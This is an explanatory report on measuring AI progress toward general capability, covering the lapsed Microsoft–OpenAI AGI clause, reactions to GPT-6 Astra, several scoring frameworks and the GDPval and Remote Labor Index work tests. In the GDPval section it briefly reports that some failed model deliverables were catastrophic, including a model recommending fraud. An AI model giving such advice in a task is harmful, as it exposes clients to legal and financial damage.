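# Tracking AI progress toward general capability without an official AGI declaration

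## Why no declaration settles whether AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested name for AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. In the 1990s, a low point for the field, a small community of researchers who still hoped to build thinking machines rallied around the term. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how the term then spread to Silicon Valley, steered trillions of dollars in investment and lost its fixed meaning.

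No test, court or regulator decides when AI has reached AGI. Anyone tracking its progress has to rely on indicators. These are repeatable measurements, and changes in them over time are evidence about general capability (competence across many kinds of work) or its use. For several years, though, one commercial contract attached consequences to AGI, and the two companies that signed it had strong reasons to define the term precisely.

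### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition does not require consciousness or human-like thinking.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and for many years their partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording over time and observes that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition than the sentence in OpenAI's charter. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and the charter does not say which humans the systems have to outperform.

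In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had set a more concrete test in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. AGI would arrive once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the test was the *ability* to generate those profits, someone would have had to forecast whether the systems could do so. Profit also doesn't measure how general a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everybody needs, and a very general system could earn little if rivals sold something similar at cost.

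OpenAI (2025) then announced on October 28, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, that an independent expert panel would verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. The announcement names no panel members and gives no criteria, although much depended on the panel's ruling, including how long OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI still said the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later they signed an amendment. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) states that revenue payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". It mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

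| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | No mention |
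| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | Through any cloud provider |

Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and OpenAI's president said much the same to reporters in September. Calendar dates had replaced the panel before it ever did its job. This is some evidence about the concept of AGI itself, because two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a profit figure and then a panel, and in the end found it simpler to do without AGI altogether.

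### What OpenAI and Nvidia said in September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that can operate ordinary computer software. Headlines that week reported that the company had announced AGI, but the remarks they were based on were more guarded and inconsistent with one another.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke at a closed press briefing, so his words come from the reporters who covered it. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. On whether people would one day date AGI to Astra, he said, "I think it might be about this model." Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, quoted at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), reported that when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman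 replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." NDTV noted that OpenAI's official documentation covers capabilities, safety measures and cybersecurity risks but makes no formal declaration.

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed AGI in a podcast interview, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes him describing AGI as very poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term". *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu Jiangfeng 吴绛枫, 2026), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that he stopped just short of calling it a marketing term. Altman also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and that a declaration would have no significance. He was still writing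 confidently about building AGI in January 2025, but by that August he had stopped finding the term useful, as *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported.

The most direct claim came from outside OpenAI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media a few days after the launch that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, connects the post to the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors that OpenAI used to train Astra and the 400,000 still to come. Huang had already said on a podcast in March 2026 that he thought AGI had been achieved, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out the repetition. It is hard to reconcile two such announcements within six months with AGI arriving as a single event.

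Huang and OpenAI both stand to gain from claims that AGI has arrived. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money; the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The claims could still be true, but they need independent support. The ARC Prize Foundation, the obvious outside source, had tested Astra on puzzles meant to measure learning in unfamiliar settings. It saw meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

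Wu distinguishes the technical claim "Astra is AGI" from the historical judgment "We are in the AGI era." Whoever makes the technical claim owes the public a definition, a list of the conditions that Astra met, and independent tests. No test could refute the historical judgment, which is the form Brockman chose.

### Why a gradual change has no date

Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman says AGI came in bits and pieces, although he had once expected one big moment. If he is right, part of the difficulty in dating AGI is that capability rises gradually, so there is no arrival date until somebody chooses a threshold.

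Suppose the share of paid tasks on which AI beats a professional climbs steadily from 30 to 70 percent over four years. AGI arrives at the end of the second year if "most" means half, and a year later if it means 60 percent. A measurement error of five points either way shifts each date by up to six months in either direction, and weighting the tasks by hours or wages changes the dates again. Loose wording can change them even more. Fortune paraphrases OpenAI's definition as AI that performs "all" economically valuable work at least as well as people, and by that definition AGI does not arrive within the four years.

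Actual disagreements resemble this example. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, thinks today's systems still fall short, since a truly intelligent one would learn better from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could accept every published test result and still disagree by years about when AGI arrives. Altman has at times put the date in the past, as when he suggested, according to Windows Central, that AGI might already have "whooshed by".

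Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects no visible turning point even in hindsight. In Wu's summary, he thinks AGI will blend into growth that was already under way, without bending any curve sharply upward. Altman has offered a reason why that could happen. In Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a digest of his August interview with the podcaster David Senra, he recalls expecting GPT-4 to overturn the software business immediately in 2023. It didn't, and he blames the economy's enormous inertia, because people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools.

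However, Karpathy's claim is about growth, which can stay smooth while the technology jumps. At the Astra briefing, OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said that the step up from the company's previous model, Sol, was larger than the step that had led to Sol. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that this comparison is based on OpenAI's own tests during training. So "gradual" means that abilities arrive at different times and in different amounts, not at a constant speed, and that no single ability amounts to AGI.

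### The case for keeping a line

Some critics think that abandoning the threshold is too convenient for the companies. The blogger behind Tech Trenches lists the charter's economic test, the reported profit test and Brockman's personal judgment, and complains that AGI has slid "from a claim you could test to a mood you cannot". Hanna and Bender (2025) had already argued in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions vary in ways that suit the finances of whoever offers them, and that the vagueness lets executives escape accountability for the money they spend, some of it public. On this view, a company that raised money by promising AGI should have to say what would count as failing to deliver it.

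Law and safety policy need thresholds because a rule must specify when it applies. A regulator can't enforce a rule that rests only on the observation that capability is rising. In September 2026, calling Astra AGI had no effect on whether OpenAI could release it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the US government's review of new models is voluntary and explicitly carries no power to clear them in advance, and that Europe has no check before release.

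A threshold much narrower than AGI did delay Astra's release. OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release for extra safety testing once it judged that Astra could reach this level, and then limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. One weakness is that OpenAI both sets the threshold and decides when a model has met it. But the threshold describes a specific ability that testers can check for, and meeting it changes what the company does.

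The October 2025 contract similarly set thresholds on computing power, which engineers can measure, for any models Microsoft might build toward AGI with OpenAI's technology before a declaration. So thresholds are needed, but that need is a reason to set them for particular dangerous abilities or measurable inputs, and only a weak reason to set a single threshold for AGI.

### Terms for following a gradual change

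Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that people excited about Astra had moved far too quickly from results on particular tests to claims about an era. Distinguishing those results from those claims requires a few terms.

A **model** is the trained system itself, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question or a picture of a screen, into an output. The numbers stay mostly fixed once training ends. GPT-6 Astra is a model. An **agent** is a model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task. When Astra fills in an online form, it receives an image of the screen and picks a click or some keystrokes. The computer carries these out and sends back a new image, and this repeats until the form is done.

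The software that runs this loop is called the **harness**, or scaffold. It gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and it can matter as much as the model does, so a score reflects both. Wu reports that on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in OpenAI's own.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. OSWorld 2.0 sets tasks on a computer. On part of it, according to OpenAI figures reported by Franzen, Astra completed 72.6 percent of the work at about 40 minutes a task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. These figures rank the two models but don't show how either compares with an office worker. That comparison requires a **human baseline**, the result or time of people on the same tasks, and the choice of people matters a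 great deal. Every baseline raises the questions Johnson asks about the phrase "smarter than humans", namely which humans, at what, and with which tools.

The word "progress" often refers to three further quantities. **Capability** is what a system can do at least some of the time. **Reliability** is how consistently it succeeds when someone repeats the task or changes it slightly. An agent that gets an invoice right nine times in ten looks very capable, but if its errors are independent, it has only about a one-in-three chance of getting ten in a row right. The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. If an agent always fails on the same kind of invoice, an office can learn not to give it those, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check every invoice.

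**Deployment** is the use of AI in real work. It can trail capability by years, but people can also hand over work they ought to check before AI is reliable enough to do it alone. Altman is an example of the lag. He told Senra that although he has a "magical" tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he still copies and pastes by hand and deals with his email much as he has for 20 years.

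## Choosing what to measure: breadth, skill level and a single score

To track general capability over time, researchers have to choose which tasks to test and which people to compare AI against, then decide whether to combine the results into one number. Four schemes make these choices very differently. Two come from Google DeepMind, and a third comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors. The fourth is an index from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress.

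### Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a framework that rates a system's performance and generality separately. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
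|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

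The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English essays are compared only with those of people fluent in English. To be rated at a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were at the Emerging level on most other tasks, so they were rated as Emerging AGI.

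The levels help sort out disagreements about when AGI arrives. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues put that claim at the Emerging level and the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level, three levels higher. So people who use these two definitions mean different levels by "AGI".

The scheme deliberately leaves out physical tasks, consciousness and deployment. A system qualifies if it can do the work, whether or not anyone uses it. The lack of a test is a more serious omission. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that the paper doesn't list the tasks, specify how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or explain how to measure human skill for comparison. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, told the magazine that choosing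 the right tasks was still "an active area of research". Until someone chooses them, rating a new model is a matter of judgment.

The rule about "most" tasks is also loose. Out of 100 tasks, a system that matched the median skilled adult on 51 and failed the other 49 could earn the same level as one that matched the median on 99. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, relays a related criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the scheme treats generality as a yes-or-no property. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces the two columns with graded levels of generality, based on how many tasks an AI agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

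### A score based on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the tasks that Levels of AGI lacks. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and takes its list of abilities from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many different mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of this work and shaped most modern IQ tests, arranges the results as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow abilities such as recalling a list at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and *A Definition of AGI* drops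 six sensory or physical ones, such as smell and touch.

The definition's ten domains are each worth 10 percent of a total AGI score, and 100 percent means AGI. An examiner gives the AI tasks adapted from human tests. To test memory storage, the examiner might ask it to summarize the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before. To test whether it makes things up, the examiner might ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. The definition specifies the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system, and two graders can arrive at different totals.

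| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

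An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58 percent, a figure people still quote. No later model, including GPT-6 Astra and its rivals, appears to have a published score yet.

GPT-5's total is more than double GPT-4's, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. Neither could carry much of what it learned in one conversation into the next. Developers partly work around this by letting a model read huge amounts of text at once, such as an entire codebase, so it needs to remember less. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

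Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question, which the theory's long record with human subjects can't answer. Repeating a string of digits, for example, tests how much a person can hold in mind, whereas a language model can look back at the digits in its input. An ordinary college graduate could fall short of the 100 percent mark, which Hendrycks and colleagues say represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas.

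Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities and that these can conflict, as in young children, who learn fast but plan badly. Her objection applies mainly to the total score, because ten separate scores can be informative even if no general intelligence underlies them.

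### How averaging can hide a zero

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that this is wrong for abilities that depend on one another. A system that can't form memories doesn't gain that ability by getting better at algebra. A geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, which makes a low score harder to offset. Suppose three systems take tests of reading, reasoning and memory, each scored out of 100.

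| System | Reading | Reasoning | Memory | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Weak memory | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 42 |
| No memory | 90 | 90 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The three systems have the same arithmetic mean. The last system's geometric mean is 0, the cube root of 90 × 90 × 0, and no improvement in reading or reasoning can raise it.

This strictness can hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on memory storage, so both have a geometric mean of exactly zero despite the 30-point improvement between them. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 16 percent. But the result depends heavily on the replacement. Replacing the zero with 1 percent would give GPT-5 about 39 percent.

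Fourati's preferred measure averages over a family of means. Each mean raises the scores to a power *p*, averages them and takes the *p*th root. This gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* nears 0, and gives the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, where low scores pull the result down even more. Averaging over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on the difficult ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, much closer to 24 percent than to the arithmetic mean. This is weak support for the measure, since percentages from unrelated tests can be close by chance.

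A measure can also avoid averaging. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a minimum for each family of abilities and grants a level only if a system's worst result in every family meets that family's minimum. Under this rule, high scores elsewhere can't hide a zero, but a system stuck on one ability stays at the same level however much it improves at everything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate results alongside the total.

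### Ten faculties and no total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in March, sets out a framework of ten faculties and proposes no total score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

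Evaluators first give the AI a wide range of tasks that target each faculty. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party audits the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate what percentage of these people the AI outperforms.

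This comparison group is much broader than the one in Levels of AGI, which compares AI with skilled adults. An AI could beat 95 percent of adults at reading a balance sheet and still be worse than most accountants.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations, and a system that scores below the median on any of them to struggle in some. Most adults would not score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. The real share is larger because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

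Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and outsiders may be unable to separate them. A model that keeps notes in a file could therefore do well on memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues might see the notes as a contortion that works around weak memory. Burnell and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent when it has a better harness.

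Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their score. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties and recommend measuring it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also leave out creativity and a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks.

The framework mostly lacks data. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and good tests don't yet exist for several faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the public announcement, announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

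### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is calculated from existing benchmark results. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, or even months, before the best systems score close to the maximum, and many pairs of models have never been tested on the same one. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used in educational testing to compare students who took different exams.

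The method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. It is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

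When capability equals difficulty, C − D is 0 and the expected score is σ(0), or 50 percent. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, so the expected score is 72 percent. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is about 0.37, so the expected score is 59 percent. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models of similar capability, but it is useful over a narrower range of capability.

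A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share no tests. Only the gap between C and D affects the fit, so adding ten points to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would fit the scores equally well. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 has no meaning on its own, and the scale has no maximum or human reference point.

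The method assumes that one number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. The method still worked fairly well on their data, which included 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

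The index is most useful for measuring pace. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the highest ECI rose by 6 points a year.

GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from just before the release, gives 165.3 for the release date, so Astra was almost exactly on trend. The index also fits Aidan Clark's remark that the step to Astra was larger than the step to Sol. Sol was about 2.4 points above GPT-5.5, and Astra is about 5 points above Sol. The larger step didn't put Astra far above the trend line because Sol had been about two points below it. These comparisons are rough, since the 90 percent intervals for leading models extend about three points either way.

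### What Astra's 166 conceals

Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for particular fields. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but refits each model's capability to benchmarks in one field. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Under the interpretation given in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Astra's mathematics score means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as the index would predict for a model with a general ECI of 170.

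Six points can make a large practical difference. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 164 and ARC-AGI's slope, the formula predicts 50 percent for a model at 164 and 78 percent for one at 170. A software company that chose Astra for its overall score would pass over Fable 5.1, which scores three points higher in software. That lead could be partly noise, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which found that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general scores would suggest.

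The index compares models with one another, so Astra's 170 reflects how it does against other models on mathematics benchmarks. It doesn't mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at software by human standards. The figures also can't be used to tell whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software over the long run, because Epoch AI's method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

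Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that publishes a rival index, found similarly uneven results across its individual tests. Astra's hallucination rate (roughly, how often it gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know) was 51 percent, down from 92 percent. On a test of long office projects, its analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse.

### When one number is enough

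The case for a single score is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. If most results rise together, one number can summarize them without losing much information, and it stays useful after individual benchmarks become too easy.

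However, the correlation doesn't prove that the models have a general ability like the one psychologists look for in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that finds AI abilities closely tied to the amount of computing power used in training, so more computing power may simply raise most scores at once. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes a related objection from François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles. He argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. Epoch AI also warns that its index can overestimate models whose developers optimize for particular benchmarks.

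An index built from comparisons between models also can't reveal a weakness they all share. If every model scored zero on a memory test, the formula would rate the test as extremely difficult, and no model's ECI would fall by much. A profile based on human abilities would show the gap.

A single score is best for questions about relative progress, such as whether the best models are improving faster than they were in 2023, or how far one company is behind another. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026. OpenAI had passed that level in early March, which puts Moonshot roughly four months behind. A profile is better for identifying what a system lacks. It can show whether the system will remember a client's preferences next week, or whether any of its abilities are below those of most adults. Levels of AGI is useful mainly for working out what somebody means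 by "AGI".

None of the four schemes can show whether an AI is ready for a particular job. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone planning to use a system for a specific purpose must also test it on that work from start to finish.

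## Testing AI on paid work across occupations

Two tests give AI the kind of work that professionals have already been paid to do, and compare its results with theirs. OpenAI built GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, matched or beat professionals in 85 percent of GDPval comparisons but completed 6 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

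### How GDPval works

To choose occupations for *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP, including finance, healthcare and government. In each sector, they picked the occupations, usually five, with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation met this condition if GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified at least 60 percent of its work as digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, accountants, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges.

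Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often reference files, and a deliverable, the finished product the professional made. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii needs a manual for booking the club's lodging. The files contain the booking steps and screenshots, and the deliverable is a branded PDF that the other concierges can follow. Each task went through about five human reviews.

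Patwardhan and colleagues say that a task takes an expert seven hours on average, although their tables give 8.6 hours for the full set. A few very long tasks raise the average, and the median is four hours. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, the same tables give a median of five hours, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives 2.34 hours. So a typical GDPval task is probably half a day's work or less.

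The published scores come from the 220 public tasks. An expert in the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks the AI's deliverable against the professional's or calls a tie, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. Each model does every task three times, and three experts judge each attempt, which gives nine verdicts per task.

An AI exactly as good as the professionals would win half the comparisons if there were no ties, and would score above 50 percent if ties counted in its favor. The verdicts are also noisy, since two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71 percent of the time. Some graders may have guessed which deliverable came from an AI, because models have recognizable styles and xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

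### GDPval results since 2025

| Model | Result against professionals | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | Wins |
| o3 | 35.2% | Wins |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | Wins |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Wins and ties |
| Best model reported at ICLR 2026 | About 74% | Wins and ties |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Wins and ties |

The first four rows come from the original paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in that round, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't design the test to favor its own models. The 74 percent figure comes from Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* poster for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the last figure, along with 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

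The table mixes two measures, wins alone and wins plus ties, because its sources do. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives both. Ties made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored 13.7 percent with ties included, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Counting ties can't explain a rise from below 15 percent to about 85 percent.

Small gaps between models are less meaningful than large ones. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3 percent on GDPval, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5, even though it beats the standard version on web research and advanced mathematics.

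The newest headline result on GDPval is GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when that model launched in September, omit GDPval and list other tests of professional work.

### What a GDPval score means for an office

AI work that loses to a professional's on GDPval is often still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a new group of experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used the work but the professional's was better. In another 23 percent, the experts disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the AI's version. In about 29 percent, they judged the work unfit for use, including roughly 3 percent in which they judged it catastrophic, as when a model gives a wrong diagnosis or recommends fraud.

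Some of the failures were also easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, and the squares disappeared. Better prompting raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points.

A high win rate saves less time than it might seem to, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a professional lets the AI try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the AI's version isn't good enough. The expected time is

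time = M + R + (1 − w)H

- M is the time the AI takes.
- R is the time the professional spends on the review, 109 minutes on average.
- w is the AI's win rate.
- H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone, 404 minutes on average.

GPT-5 finished its tasks in roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times faster than the professionals. But a professional who tries GPT-5 first also spends 109 minutes reviewing its output and, given its win rate of 39 percent, has to redo the task 61 percent of the time, which takes 404 minutes. The average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. GPT-4o won so rarely that trying it first would have slowed the professional down.

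With a score of 85 percent and the other times unchanged, the same formula gives a rough total of 174 minutes, which is 2.3 times faster than working alone. The review would take up more than 60 percent of that time, so faster checking would then save more time than a better model. The formula underestimates the time saved because it assumes that the professional starts again even when the AI's version is usable. But it also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which overstates the benefit of using AI.

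### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started from the job categories on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, instead of economic statistics. Of Upwork's 64 categories, the researchers ruled out those that didn't suit a standardized test, such as local photography. They advertised in the remaining 43 for samples of past work, paying an average of $41 per sample. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours through Upwork.

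Mazeika and colleagues kept 240 of 550 initial projects, in 23 categories. Most came from Upwork, but a few came from elsewhere or were made to order. The freelancers had charged about $144,000 for the whole set. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the deliverable the freelancer produced. The researchers keep 230 projects private so AI developers can't train on them.

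An evaluator studies the brief, then compares the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and gives one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work falls short of the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and its overall quality is higher than the freelancer's.

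Three people evaluate each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a score of 2 or 3. People still do all the official scoring because an automated judge greatly overrated the newest models.

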